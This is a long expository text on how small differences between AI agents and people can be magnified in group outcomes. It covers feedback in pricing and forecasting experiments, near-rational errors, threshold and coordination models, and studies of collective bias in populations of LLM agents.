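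When 1% of agents differ from the rest, it hardly matters whether they take a fixed action or have an offset in their response rule. Under positive feedback, the offset has three times the effect of the fixed action when 10% of agents differ, and 21 times the effect when all of them do. A pilot in which a few firms try out an agent could therefore understate the effect of everybody using it. A test would have to vary the opponent's behaviour to reveal the difference between the two kinds of agent, because both could make the same choice against one fixed opponent.

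Decades before LLMs, economists studied similar minorities, made up of less rational people rather than AI agents. In *Rational Expectations and the Limits of Rationality* (1985), John Haltiwanger and Michael Waldman analysed populations in which some agents form expectations better than others. Their *Limited Rationality and Strategic Complements* (1989) found that naive agents have a disproportionate effect on an economy's equilibrium under strategic complements. Sophisticated agents anticipate the naive agents' errors, and their best response is to move partly in the same direction. Under substitutes, their best response is to move in the opposite direction, which weakens the naive agents' influence.

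*Bounded Rationality and Strategic Complementarity in a Macroeconomic Model* applies the idea to monetary policy and reaches a result close to Hadfield and Koh's claim about AI. In the classical version of the model, where people have rational expectations, policy they can foresee has no effect on output. Small departures from rational expectations change this conclusion only slightly on their own, but with strategic complements they can have large effects, and policy then moves output. Because the model is deliberately simple, the result shows that magnification can happen but gives little idea of how large it would be in a real economy.

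*When Does "Economic Man" Dominate Social Behavior?* (Colin Camerer and Ernst Fehr, 2006) applies the argument to people's motives as well as their mistakes. A selfish minority can make a whole group uncooperative if its behaviour gives the cooperative majority reason to copy it. A cooperative minority can also make the whole group cooperate if it gives selfish people an incentive to do so.

Players' choices can reinforce one another in a public goods game. Suppose 90% of players contribute whatever the average was in the last round, and the other 10% contribute nothing. The average then falls by a tenth every round. If it starts at 10 tokens, it drops to about 3.5 after ten rounds and keeps falling towards zero, even though 90% of players would have kept giving 10 if the others had. Reinforcement can also increase cooperation, as in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. If enough players return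 cooperation, a selfish player may cooperate for most of the game to keep a partner cooperating.

Camerer and Fehr's argument implies that the feedback slope depends partly on who is playing. In the one-round pricing game, Low is the best response whatever the other player does, so a purely selfish player always chooses Low and has a slope of zero. High prices spread between two people only because they reciprocate. Replacing people with agents that don't reciprocate would change the slope as well as the starting point, and might remove the feedback altogether.

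### Price setting after a shock

The forecasting markets show that the sign of the feedback matters, but they don't separate rational players from naive ones. In *Limited Rationality and Strategic Interaction* (2007, first circulated in 2002), Fehr and Tyran set out to test Haltiwanger and Waldman's theory directly. Students in groups of four each set a price from 1 to 30 in every period and stated the average price they expected from the other three. Prices were complements in ten groups and substitutes in nine.

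The two versions had the same equilibrium, the same earnings in it, and the same penalty for missing the best response by a given amount. They differed only in whether the best response rose or fell with the others' average price. The feedback was strong because over much of the range the best response moved one for one with that average.

After fifteen periods, when players were used to an average equilibrium price of 25, the experimenters halved the money supply, a number that scales all prices. This lowered the average equilibrium price to 12.5 but left the real value of equilibrium earnings unchanged. Players received new payoff tables and time to study them, and changing a price cost nothing. Players who were rational and expected the others to be rational too would have moved to the new equilibrium immediately.

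| After the shock | Complements | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Average price in the first period, relative to equilibrium | 6.6 above | 1.2 below |
| Average expectation in the first period, relative to equilibrium | 8.0 above | 0.9 above |
| Choices exactly at equilibrium in the first two periods | 23% | 67% |
| Periods in which prices differed significantly from equilibrium | 8 | 0 |

Players in both versions chose almost exactly the best response to what they expected. The delay under complements came from their expectations, which stayed close to the old price. Large income losses lasted about twelve periods under complements and two under substitutes. The size of these losses is a poor guide to losses in real markets, though, because Fehr and Tyran made mistakes expensive so that players would have a strong reason to respond correctly.

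They also simulated the game to see how long a group with two types of player takes to reach the new equilibrium. Adaptive players expect the last period's average price to continue. Rational players know how many adaptive players there are and predict their prices correctly.

| Adaptive players among the four | Complements | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12th period after the shock | 12th period |
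| 3 | 11th | 3rd |
| 1 | 4th | 2nd |

If all four players are adaptive, the price takes as long to settle under substitutes, where it swings from one side of the equilibrium to the other, as it does under complements, where it creeps down. Replacing one of them with a rational player cuts the time from twelve periods to three under substitutes, because that player moves against the other three. Under complements, it saves only one period, because the rational player mostly goes along with them. An offsetting market therefore needs a player who anticipates the others' error if it is to settle quickly. Four copies of one model with the same backward-looking habit would not include such a player.

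In some of the games described earlier, AI agents are more rational than people. The simulations also suggest that a few such agents among people could quickly correct human errors in a market with substitutes. In a market with complements, they would do best by imitating the errors, so the outcome would hardly change. A large behavioural gap in individual tests could then produce almost no difference in the group.

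### When the market changes the size of the error

Haltiwanger and Waldman's theory and the minority formula both take the mix of rational and naive players as given. Fehr and Tyran found that this was not enough to explain their data. The price path under substitutes resembled that of a group with one adaptive player. Under complements, the best-fitting simulation started from the prices players actually chose in the first period after the shock and treated all four players as adaptive from then on. By Fehr and Tyran's measure, 49% of players under substitutes had rational expectations after the shock, compared with only 26% under complements. This was not just a chance difference in ability between the groups, since both had played the equilibrium without trouble before the shock.

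Fehr and Tyran argue that people notice backward-looking expectations more easily under substitutes. If everyone expects the old high price, they all respond with very low prices, so the forecast is far too high. Under complements, they all respond with fairly high prices, so the forecast is nearly right. In one mix they calculated, with three adaptive players and one rational one, an adaptive player's expectation was off by 17 units under substitutes and by 2 under complements. The larger error is easier to notice and costs players more, which gives them a better reason to change.

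The multiplier treats δ as a fixed property of the agent, but an agent that learns may lose its tilt in an offsetting market and keep it in a reinforcing one. The two kinds of market would then differ more than the formula predicts, and a gap measured in one would be a poor guide to the gap in the other. How far this applies to LLM agents depends on how well they learn from their own errors, and the earlier evidence on that is mixed. The stronger models in the rock-paper-scissors experiment picked up patterns faster than people, while the Qwen agents in the public goods game did not seem to revise their expectations.

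The original errors in the pricing game came from anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a familiar number (here, the old price), and money illusion, the tendency to judge money by its nominal amount rather than by what it can buy. The payoff tables in the main experiment listed nominal earnings, which players had to divide by the others' average price to find their real earnings. When Fehr and Tyran gave other groups tables that already showed real earnings, prices under complements differed significantly from equilibrium for four periods instead of eight. Under substitutes, prices did not differ significantly from equilibrium with either table.

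Another test changed only how the payoffs were presented. Some groups played with the real tables until they had been at the new equilibrium for at least ten periods. The experimenters then restarted the game with nominal tables that described exactly the same payoffs. After the restart, players expected others to charge 4.6 units above equilibrium under complements and 2.2 units above under substitutes. Actual prices stayed significantly above equilibrium for three periods under complements but never differed significantly from it under substitutes. Only four groups played under complements and three under substitutes, so the exact numbers are uncertain. The change resembles rewording a prompt, which can shift an LLM's choices even when the rules stay the same. If LLM agents respond in a similar way, the same rewording could matter much more in one market than in another.

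*Does Money Illusion Matter?* (2001), an earlier experiment by the same economists, separated people's own confusion from their doubts about others. It used a pricing game with complements in which the average equilibrium price fell from 18 to 6. Some subjects played in groups of four people, and others against programmed opponents whose responses they knew. People adjusted much faster against the programs. Most of the delay in the human groups therefore came from players who kept their prices high because they expected others to adjust slowly, which was the right choice as long as others did. The amplification factor requires the same comparison.

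### Repeated shocks and new players

In Fehr and Tyran's pricing game, prices eventually reached the new equilibrium even when they were complements, so the magnified errors were temporary. Cooper, Schneider and Waldman (2017), in *Limited rationality and the strategic environment*, used guessing games to test whether groups still reach equilibrium when conditions keep changing. In one well-known game of this kind, players aim for two thirds of the average. Guesses are then complements with a slope of two thirds, so if every player persistently went 5 above the best response, the average would settle at 15 instead of 0. Cooper and colleagues changed the payoffs from time to time and regularly replaced some players with inexperienced ones. Both changes could slow the approach to equilibrium considerably, and possibly prevent the group from reaching it.

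A follow-up by Cooper, Schneider and Waldman (2020) ran the test in Fehr and Tyran's pricing game. Under complements, players didn't adjust immediately to a repeated shock, at least the first few times it recurred, and new players again slowed everyone's adjustment. Players adjusted faster after the later shocks than in the guessing game, so experience helps, but how much depends on the game.

Markets with AI agents are likely to have a steady supply of inexperienced players. A firm that switches to a new model, or starts an agent without a record of earlier rounds, replaces an experienced participant with a new one. If many firms use the same model, they may all switch in the same week. The experiments added only a few newcomers at a time, all of them human, so we can't tell from them how large the effect would be in these markets. But they suggest that if new agents keep arriving, an error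 could keep a market with complements away from equilibrium even if each agent would unlearn it within a few rounds.

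## Why errors that cost an agent little can move the outcome a lot

Agents may keep making the same error because they lose very little by it. The economists George Akerlof and Janet Yellen developed this idea in two 1985 papers, *Can Small Deviations from Rationality Make Significant Differences to Economic Equilibria?* and *A Near-Rational Model of the Business Cycle, with Wage and Price Inertia*. They called behaviour near-rational if it is not optimal but loses the agent very little, and showed that it can still change an economy's equilibrium significantly.

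### Payoffs are flat near the best response

A shop that charges too little earns too little on each sale, and one that charges too much loses too many customers. Profit rises as the price approaches the best one and falls beyond it, so at the best price itself the profit curve is level. A slightly wrong price therefore costs the shop almost nothing. The simplest curve with this shape is a parabola:

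payoff = M − k × (action − best response)²

Suppose an agent that misses its best response by δ earns M − kδ², where M is the most it can earn given what the others do and k determines how quickly the payoff drops. The miss loses it kδ², so halving the miss cuts the loss to a quarter. Other smooth payoff curves give nearly the same result for small misses. Their slope at the peak is zero, so no part of the loss is proportional to δ, and the δ² part is normally the largest one left.

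The group outcome, by contrast, shifts in proportion to the miss, however small. If everyone misses by δ in the same direction, the average action moves by δ/(1 − λ), where λ is the feedback slope. With k = 1 and λ = 0.5, a miss of 0.1 lowers each agent's payoff by 0.01 and shifts the average by 0.2, which is 20 times the payoff loss. A miss of 0.01 lowers each agent's payoff by 0.0001 and shifts the average by 0.02, which is 200 times the loss.

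This effect is separate from the multiplier. Without feedback, the average moves by exactly δ and the amplification factor is one, yet the agent loses just as little payoff from the error. Flat payoffs don't themselves enlarge the gap between AI agents and people, but they help explain why it might last long enough for feedback to do so.

### A business cycle from unchanged prices

Akerlof and Yellen's business-cycle model starts with a change in the money supply, such as a 5% increase. If every firm raised its prices and wages by 5%, output and employment would stay the same, but some firms leave theirs unchanged. This costs them little, partly because each firm's product differs somewhat from its rivals', so a price that is slightly off wins or loses only some customers. Firms also set wages to maximise profit, given that better pay makes people work harder, and a small departure from the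 best wage barely reduces profit. That wage is higher than firms need to pay to fill their jobs, which leaves unemployed people whom they can hire when sales rise.

When the money supply increases, firms that don't adjust their prices lose an amount proportional to the square of the increase. But their old prices hold down the general price level, so people's money buys more, and output and employment rise roughly in proportion to the increase. This happens even if everyone expected it.

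Suppose a shop has constant unit costs and sells about 3% more for every 1% it cuts its price. If it charges 5% less than the most profitable price, it loses less than 1% of its profit but sells about 17% more. Now suppose the money supply grows by 5%, and half of all firms keep their old prices while the other half raise theirs by 5%. The average price rises by about 2.5%, so the larger money supply buys about 2.5% more. Firms that optimise won't undo this. Prices in the model are complements, so their best response to the unchanged prices is to raise their own by less than 5%.

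### Earnings and prices in the forecasting market

The forecasting experiment by Heemeijer and colleagues paid participants real money based on their accuracy. They earned 1300 − (1300/49) × (forecast error)² credits per round, and nothing if they missed by 7 or more. The table combines this rule with the two price rules, for agents that all forecast too high by the same amount in every round. It leaves out the small random noise in the price.

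| Forecast too high by | Earnings per round | Loss | Steady price, positive feedback | Steady price, negative feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,300 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.1 | 1,300 | 0.02% | 62 | 60.0 |
| 0.5 | 1,293 | 0.5% | 70 | 59.8 |
| 1 | 1,273 | 2.0% | 80 | 59.5 |
| 2 | 1,194 | 8.2% | 100 | 59.0 |

An error of 1 costs about 2% of earnings and raises the price in the positive market by a third. At 2,600 credits to the euro, a participant who made that error in all fifty rounds would have lost 51 cents out of a possible €25. An error of 0.5 would have cost 13 cents.

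Random noise makes such a small loss hard to notice. The noise had a standard deviation of half a unit, which reduced even a perfect forecaster's earnings by about 0.5% on average, as much as a constant error of 0.5 would. A participant who forecast with and without that constant error, and compared only the earnings, would need about 32 rounds of each before the difference in average earnings reached two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance. If they instead averaged their forecast errors, counting those that were too high as positive and those that were too low as negative, they would need only four rounds.

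An LLM agent that receives only its earnings as feedback would have the same difficulty. An agent that can see its past forecasts next to the actual prices has enough information to find the error quickly, but it would gain little by looking for it.

Low cost isn't the only reason errors last, since prices in Fehr and Tyran's game recovered slowly under complements even though mistakes were expensive.

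Although the two kinds of market behaved differently, nearly all participants earned close to the maximum in both. Four of the seven positive-feedback groups earned more than the negative-feedback groups did as a whole. Negative feedback made prices hard to predict in the first few rounds, while participants with positive feedback could do well almost immediately by forecasting close to the last price.

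### What a payoff score leaves out

Suppose a benchmark scores forecasting agents by their share of the maximum earnings. One agent always forecasts 1 too high, another always 1 too low, and a third is off by 1 in a random direction each time. All three score 98%, because earnings depend on the squared error, which is the same whether a forecast is too high or too low. But the direction of the errors determines which way the market moves. A large positive-feedback market of copies of the first agent would settle at 80, and one of copies of the second at 40. With copies of the third, the price would stay near 60, provided their errors were independent.

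The score can also rank agents in the wrong order. An agent that always forecasts 1 too high scores 98%, while an agent that misses by 1.5 in a random direction scores 95%. Yet a market made up of copies of the second agent would stay closer to 60 than a market made up of copies of the first.

The same problem affects comparisons between AI agents and people. Equal benchmark scores show that two populations are about equally far from the optimum, but the populations may still be far from each other. If people always forecast 0.5 too low and AI agents 0.5 too high, each group loses 0.5% of its earnings, so they would get the same benchmark score. But the human market would settle at 50 and the AI market at 70.

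In other markets, a shared error can raise every seller's earnings. If all sellers charge slightly too much, each loses a little from its own error but gains customers because its rivals are expensive too. That gain is proportional to δ, so for small errors it exceeds the loss. Buyers pay the higher prices, and a benchmark that measures sellers' profits would score the error as good performance.

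### A negotiation with similar totals

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that humans and LLM agents earned similar amounts in a trading game but behaved very differently. The game had three players, who each started with ten chips of every colour. Green chips were worth $0.50 to everyone, while each player had private values between $0.10 and $1 for the other colours. In each of nine turns, one player offered chips of one colour in exchange for chips of another, and the other two accepted or declined. The 216 human participants kept the value they gained from trading (their surplus). Groups of LLM agents, all running on GPT-4o or all on Gemini 1.5 Pro, then played from the same starting positions.

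| Game with three colours | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the largest possible surplus | 59% | 62% |
| Chips given per chip received, accepted offers | 1.04 | 1.77 |
| Proposer's average gain, accepted offers | $1.21 | $0.44 |

The difference in surplus could easily have arisen by chance, and with four colours both groups achieved 54%. But people mostly proposed swapping similar numbers of chips, while GPT-4o often offered more than it asked for, sometimes five chips for one. Other GPT-4o agents readily accepted these offers, so their groups rejected few trades. People proposed riskier trades that would earn them more if someone accepted.

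Total surplus doesn't measure this generosity, because whatever the proposer gives up goes to the player who accepts. In a group of copies of the same agent, each copy takes both roles, so the transfers largely even out. If GPT-4o traded with people who bargained as they did in the human groups, it would probably lose some of its gains to them, which the 62% figure doesn't show. A program that Qian and colleagues wrote specially for the game achieved the highest surplus, 80%, by asking for more chips than it gave, though other players often rejected its offers. An agent that bargained quite unlike people would therefore come first in a ranking by surplus.

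A single measure of behaviour would not have solved the problem either. Two smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, proposed trading exactly one chip for one in about 90% of their offers. This looks much like the human habit of balanced swaps, but the models earned considerably less than people.

The experiment shows that outcome scores can hide differences in behaviour, but it does not demonstrate amplification. Every group contained only one kind of player, and nobody tested people and LLMs against the same fixed partners. GPT-4o and people differed a lot in their offers but little in the total, which is the opposite of what amplification would produce, although the two differences are in different units and can't be divided to give an amplification factor. GPT-4o's choices also may not have been near-rational, because its agents often committed chips early and then couldn't take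 better trades later.

### Where small errors are expensive

Akerlof and Yellen's argument requires a payoff curve that is smooth and level at the best response. In the one-round pricing game, the best response is to charge Low every time, which puts a firm's share of High prices at its minimum of zero, and the curve is not level there. Against a rival that charges Low, each percentage point a firm adds to its share of High prices costs it $8 out of $600, so the loss is proportional to δ instead of δ².

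Economists call it a corner solution when a player's payoff is still rising at the limit of what the player can choose. The payoff then has no flat top where small errors would barely lower it. A player who cares only about money is in this position in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, and in a public goods game where each token given returns less than a token to the giver. Errors that barely lower the payoff therefore can't explain why an AI agent cooperates in such games. The agent may have a different goal, in which case cooperating isn't an error by its own standard, or the game may repeat and cooperating now may raise its later payoffs.

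Payoffs can also fall steeply on both sides of the best response. If two shops sell identical goods and customers compare prices, the one that charges a cent more may lose nearly all its sales. Akerlof and Yellen's model avoids this by having firms sell different products. *Demand Disturbances and Aggregate Fluctuations* extends the argument to competitive markets by moving the error from prices to production. If some firms hire and produce more when demand rises, they lose little, but this lets changes in demand affect total output. If AI shopping agents check every seller, firms could lose a lot from wrong prices but still lose little from errors in hiring or production.

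A small percentage loss can also add up to a lot of money. Losing half a per cent of earnings cost a student in Amsterdam 13 cents, but a firm that runs a million copies of an agent could recover the loss from all of them with one correction. Developers may therefore fix errors that a human trader would not bother with, but they would first have to find them, which is hard to do from an overall profit figure.

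### Whether competition removes the error

Even if nobody corrects an error that does little harm to the agents making it, they may gradually lose ground to agents that don't make it. Suppose an investment fund's growth factor is 2% smaller than its rivals' each period. If they all started equal, the fund will be half their size after about 34 periods, or about 138 if its growth factor is only 0.5% smaller. Competition therefore acts most slowly against the errors that harm an agent least, and some firms can escape it for longer. *Irrationality proofness* (2013) points out that a firm with a compensation payment, such as free carbon permits, can keep making inefficient decisions without going bankrupt.

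Kopányi, Rabanal and colleagues (2018), in *Can successful forecasters help stabilize asset prices in a learning to forecast experiment?*, added competition to the positive-feedback market. They ran 29 markets with six students in each. In nine, all forecasts counted equally towards the price. In the other 20, a forecast counted for more if the forecaster had been accurate in the last three rounds. Under the milder version of this rule, a forecaster who is always off by 1 has about 90% as much influence as a perfectly accurate one, compared with less than 1% under the stricter version.

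The mild rule brought prices closer to 60 in markets that were already stable, while the strict rule made unstable markets less stable. In four of the ten markets under the strict rule, the gap between the highest and lowest prices in the last forty rounds was 34 to 53 units. The largest gap with equal weights was 24. Two markets under the mild rule had even wider gaps, apparently because of typing errors (one participant entered 602.8).

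Competition could backfire in this way because the rule measured accuracy against the market price, not against the equilibrium of 60. When the price is 80, someone who forecasts 60 is off by 20 and loses almost all influence, while someone who forecasts 81 keeps most of it under the mild rule. A forecaster who says 80 does best. If such forecasters replaced half of those who are always 1 too high, the price would fall from 80 to 70, so competition can gradually reduce a constant error without rewarding anyone for knowing the equilibrium. But this requires agents that differ from one another. If every firm runs the same model with the same error, none earns less than its rivals, so competition has no basis for removing any of them.

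## Small differences that decide between several equilibria

The multiplier 1/(1 − λ) shows how far a small difference shifts an equilibrium, assuming the group has only one. When agents respond strongly enough to one another, there may be several equilibria, and a small difference between AI agents and people could lead the two groups to different ones. The gap between the groups would then depend on where those equilibria lie, and hardly at all on the size of the original difference.

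### Basins of attraction

Suppose many firms each use payment system A or B and trade with one another at random. A trade earns each firm $2 if both use A, $3 if both use B, and nothing if their systems don't match. If a share p of the firms uses A, a firm earns 2p per trade on average with A and 3(1 − p) with B. A is therefore better when p is above 0.6, and B is better when p is below 0.6. Everyone using A is a Nash equilibrium, and so is everyone using B, although every firm earns more when they all use B.

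Equilibrium selection is the process by which a group reaches one of several equilibria. In this example, suppose that in every round some firms switch to whichever system earns more. If more than 60% of firms start with A, the rest gradually join them, and if fewer do, they all end up with B. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a group ends up at that equilibrium. Here, the basin of A is every starting point with more than 60% of firms using A, and the basin of B is every starting point with less than 60%.

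Now suppose 61% of AI agents would start with A, but only 59% of people. The AI agents all end up with A and the people all end up with B, so a 2-point gap grows to 100 points, an amplification factor of 50. If the starting shares were 50% for AI agents and 30% for people, both groups would end up with B and the 20-point gap would disappear. The factor from one case would not help predict the other. To predict the outcome, a researcher would need to know where the boundary between the basins lies and how close to it each group starts.

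### A riot that depends on one person

The best-known example of this sensitivity is in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978), which describes a hypothetical crowd of 100 people in a square. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

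Then Granovetter replaces the person whose threshold is 1 with someone whose threshold is 2. The same person breaks a window, but nobody else will join a lone rioter, so the riot ends with one participant. A newspaper would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, even though 99 of the 100 people are the same.

Both crowds follow the rule r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], where r(t) is the share of the crowd rioting at time t and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower. A crowd is in equilibrium when F(r) = r. In the original crowd, this happens only when everyone riots. The altered crowd has two equilibria, with 1 rioter and with 100, because two people rioting at the outset would still have drawn in everybody else. Changing one threshold created a new equilibrium close to the starting point, and the crowd stopped there.

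We can measure the behavioural gap between the crowds by fixing the number of rioters and counting how many people would riot. The counts differ by one person when there is one rioter and are otherwise the same. Once people react to one another, the outcomes differ by 99 people, so the amplification factor is 99. A researcher who tested both crowds with only 10, 30 and 50 rioters would have found no gap.

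Granovetter also looked at thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. As the standard deviation rises from zero to about 12.2, the final number of rioters rises gradually to about six. Just above 12.2, it jumps to nearly 100. Two groups with the same average can therefore behave very differently because one is slightly more varied. This could matter for AI agents, since copies of one model often vary less than people do. A hundred identical agents with a threshold of 25 would never start a riot, while almost everyone would join in a human crowd with the same average and a standard deviation of 13.

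Chance also affects how many people riot. If crowds of 100 gather at random from a large city where each threshold from 0 to 99 is equally common, 37% of them contain nobody with a threshold of 0. Another 14% contain one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1. Just over half of the crowds therefore end up with one rioter or none, even though they all come from the same population. Under these conditions, comparing a single AI group with a single human group would prove very little.

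Granovetter's model assumes that people follow their thresholds exactly, which makes the crowd's behaviour unusually sensitive to small changes in thresholds. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) simulated people who sometimes act too early or too late, with an average error rate of 3%. They used groups of 100 at Granovetter's critical point, where the average threshold is 25 and the standard deviation is 12.2. Only a quarter of the riots reached nearly everyone without errors, but all of them did within about 25 steps when errors were added, because someone eventually joined before their threshold was met and filled the gap that had stopped the riot from spreading. In groups of ten, the outcome remained hard to predict.

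LLM agents also usually choose somewhat randomly, so the outcome in a large group of them is less likely to depend on one agent than it is in Granovetter's crowd. But this randomness doesn't cancel a bias that all the agents share.

### How a 51% preference can decide for everyone

Suppose options A and B have equal payoffs, so the boundary between their basins is at 50%. Each agent first chooses independently, with a 51% probability of choosing A, and from then on everyone follows the majority. Among N agents, the number who first choose A is on average 0.01N above half, and its chance variation, measured by the standard deviation, is about 0.5√N. As the group gets larger, A's average lead grows faster than the chance variation. The lead is 0.02√N standard deviations, or 0.63 for 1,000 agents and 2 for 10,000.

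The table shows the resulting probability that A leads, with ties split evenly. The last column compares the agents with people who pick each option half the time, so the two groups' behaviour differs by one percentage point.

| Number of agents | Probability that A leads | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 1 |
| 100 | 58% | 8 |
| 1,000 | 74% | 24 |
| 10,000 | 98% | 48 |

The agents are the same in the top and bottom rows. The factor can't go above 50, because A would win half the time among people and can't win more than 100% of the time. By contrast, in a forecasting or pricing game with a single equilibrium, the multiplier depends on the feedback slope and doesn't automatically rise with the number of agents.

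The calculation relies on the boundary being near 50%. In the example of the two payment systems, the boundary was at 60%. A group of 10,000 agents would almost always end up with B in that case, whether each agent picked A with a probability of 51% or 50%, so the tilt would have no effect on the outcome.

### The same payoffs shown in two ways

Experiments with people confirm that a difference as minor as how payoffs are presented can determine which equilibrium players reach. *Money Illusion and Coordination Failure* (Fehr and Tyran, 2004) used a game with an inefficient equilibrium, meaning that another would have left players better off. Groups converged to the inefficient equilibrium when they saw their payoffs in nominal terms, and to the efficient one when they saw the same payoffs in real terms.

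In Fehr and Tyran's other pricing games, which had only one equilibrium, groups took longer to reach it when payoffs were nominal, but they still got there. When a game has several equilibria, a group can stay at the wrong one permanently, because once everyone has settled there, no single player can gain by leaving, even one who understands the payoffs perfectly.

People who faced the same kind of problem alone gradually stopped confusing nominal and real payoffs. In groups, the confusion had a strong and persistent effect, which *Money Illusion and Coordination Failure* attributes to players' uncertainty about what the others would do. Individual tests can therefore be a poor guide to group behaviour. A test of experienced individuals would find almost no error, while groups of equally experienced people could still be stuck at the equilibrium that the error had led them to.

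### Conventions among people and LLM agents

The clearest evidence on equilibrium selection by LLM agents comes from the naming game. In each round, two randomly paired players name something without consulting each other. They gain points if they give the same name and lose points if they don't. Any name can become the group's convention, so each name is a possible equilibrium. When Damon Centola and Andrea Baronchelli ran the game with people, groups of 24 reliably reached agreement if their interactions had the right structure (*Penn profs name game shows how social norms arise*, Penn Today, 2015).

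In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) replaced the people with copies of an LLM. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama in separate groups of 24 agents. Each agent chose from ten letters and could see only its own last five rounds, and the prompt didn't mention a wider population. Every group still settled on a single letter, most within a few dozen rounds per agent. Groups of up to 200 agents also settled on one letter.

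If the agents had no preference, each letter should have won about equally often. Some letters won much more often than others, and the most frequent winners differed between models. In two of the models, this happened even though agents with an empty memory chose among the ten letters about evenly. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias, because it arises from interaction and asking single agents for their first choice can't reveal it.

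They traced its origin in a simpler game with only the letters Q and M. The table shows what a Llama 3.1 agent did with different memories.

| What the agent remembers | Probability that it picks M next |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.8% |
| Played Q, partner played M | 95.1% |
| Played M, partner played Q | 0.5% |
| Played Q against M, then M against Q | 54.9% |
| Played M against Q, then Q against M | 84.8% |

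After one mismatch, the agent nearly always switches to its partner's letter. If both agents do this, they miss each other again, and each then has two failures to interpret. The last two rows of the table are mirror images, with Q and M swapped. An agent that treated the letters alike would pick M in one case as often as it picked Q in the other, so the two percentages for M would add up to 100. They add up to about 140, so the agent leans towards M when its experience gives it no reason to.

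By the third round, agents picked M about 56% of the time overall. M then appeared more often in successful rounds, which gave other agents more reason to use it, and most groups ended up with M. The bias was therefore already present in how each agent responded to its memories, so a test that gave the agent no memories could not have detected it.

Flint Ashery and colleagues also measured how firmly a convention holds. They took a group that had agreed on a letter and added agents that always used the other one. The share of such agents needed to convert the group ranged from 2% (one agent in the groups of 48 used for Llama 3) to 67%, depending on the model and the starting letter. In a similar experiment with people, the share was about 25%. The favoured letter was harder to dislodge, so it had a larger basin of attraction than its rival. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without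 any outside pressure.

### Amplified, created and reversed preferences

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, August 2026) is a follow-up study that tested how these biases change with group size. Its agents played the naming game with two words at a time. Each agent again remembered its last five rounds, and it gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. The four models were GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Microsoft's Phi-4 and QwQ-32B from the Qwen family, all from 2024 or early 2025. Every group consisted of copies of one model.

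The eleven word pairs, such as "man" and "woman" or "short" and "tall", came mostly from topics on which earlier work had found LLMs to be sensitive to bias. The researchers recorded how likely each model was to choose each word given every possible memory, then used those probabilities to simulate groups instead of calling the model each time. This let them repeat the game thousands of times and, according to Shamim Quadir of City St George's, University of London, run it with up to a million agents.

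Interaction changed the agents' preferences in three ways:

- Amplification: agents that slightly preferred a word on their own agreed on it much more often as a group. Given "American" and "Mexican", for example, groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents strengthened an existing preference for "Mexican".
- Creation: agents with no initial preference developed one as a group. GPT-4o and Llama agents started out neutral between "White" and "African", but their groups favoured "African".
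- Reversal: agents preferred one word on their own, but their groups agreed on the other. Single agents of both models leaned towards "straight" over "gay", while groups of 24 usually settled on "gay".

A standard mathematical model of the naming game gives each agent a fixed preference and produces only amplification. Creation and reversal require agents whose preference depends on what they remember, as it did with Q and M.

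Larger groups were more predictable for every model and word pair. Flint and colleagues report the following probabilities for GPT-4o with "White" and "African":

| Agents in the group | Probability of agreeing on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.599 |
| 10 | 0.720 |
| 100 | 0.981 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 |

The pattern resembles the 51% example, with a larger tilt. A majority vote would match the naming game's probabilities for groups of 3, 10 and 100 agents if each agent independently chose "African" between 57% and 60% of the time. The real agents began at about 50%, so the game seems to have added a tilt of seven to ten points, and group size seems to account for most of the remaining increase in probability. This is only a comparison, because agents in the naming game choose repeatedly.

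In small groups, early luck can put one word into most agents' memories before their reactions to those memories have much effect. The result then mainly reflects the agents' first choices. In larger groups, luck averages out and the agents' reactions determine the result. This helps to explain why Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in groups of six or more. Testing only a pair of Llama agents would therefore have led to the wrong prediction for a group of 24.

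The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents (Llama with "short" and "tall") to about 10,000 (Qwen with "Black" and "White"), so testing a single group size would not have been enough. The main patterns held at other temperatures, memory lengths and payoffs. When agents could also send each other short explanations, groups still developed new biases that grew with group size, but it is unclear whether reversal occurs in that version.

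### Opposite conventions from similar agents

The result for the pair "her" and "his" comes closest to Hadfield and Koh's claim. When single agents chose between these words with an empty memory, all four models had nearly identical tendencies. But groups of agents reached opposite equilibria, with Qwen and Phi agents converging on "her" and GPT-4o and Llama agents on "his".

Flint Ashery and colleagues compare single agents with groups of copies, and one AI model with another, but they tested no people. If one of those populations had been human, the result would be a striking case of amplification. Human groups may favour some of the same words. The human naming games show that people also form conventions, but Flint Ashery and colleagues call for further experiments on whether human groups develop a similar collective bias.

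The models' first choices were nearly identical, but a first choice is only one of the 1,365 responses that describe an agent in this game, one for each possible memory. The models must have differed in some of the other responses, perhaps by a lot. The her/his result is therefore strong evidence that models that differ little on one measure can produce very different outcomes, but weaker evidence that agents who are similar in every situation would diverge.

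In this study, "bias" means that a group favours one of two equally rewarding words. Neither word is correct, and settling on "gay" or "African" doesn't show that the agents hold an opinion about anybody. Flint and colleagues describe the bias as internal to the coordination task and distinguish it from a departure from human values. The same models might prefer different words in a conversation or a hiring decision.

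### The equation for very large groups

To explain why large groups always reach the same result, Flint and colleagues use a mean-field theory. This is a method from physics that treats a population as so large that individual luck averages out. It tracks the share of agents with each possible memory:

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

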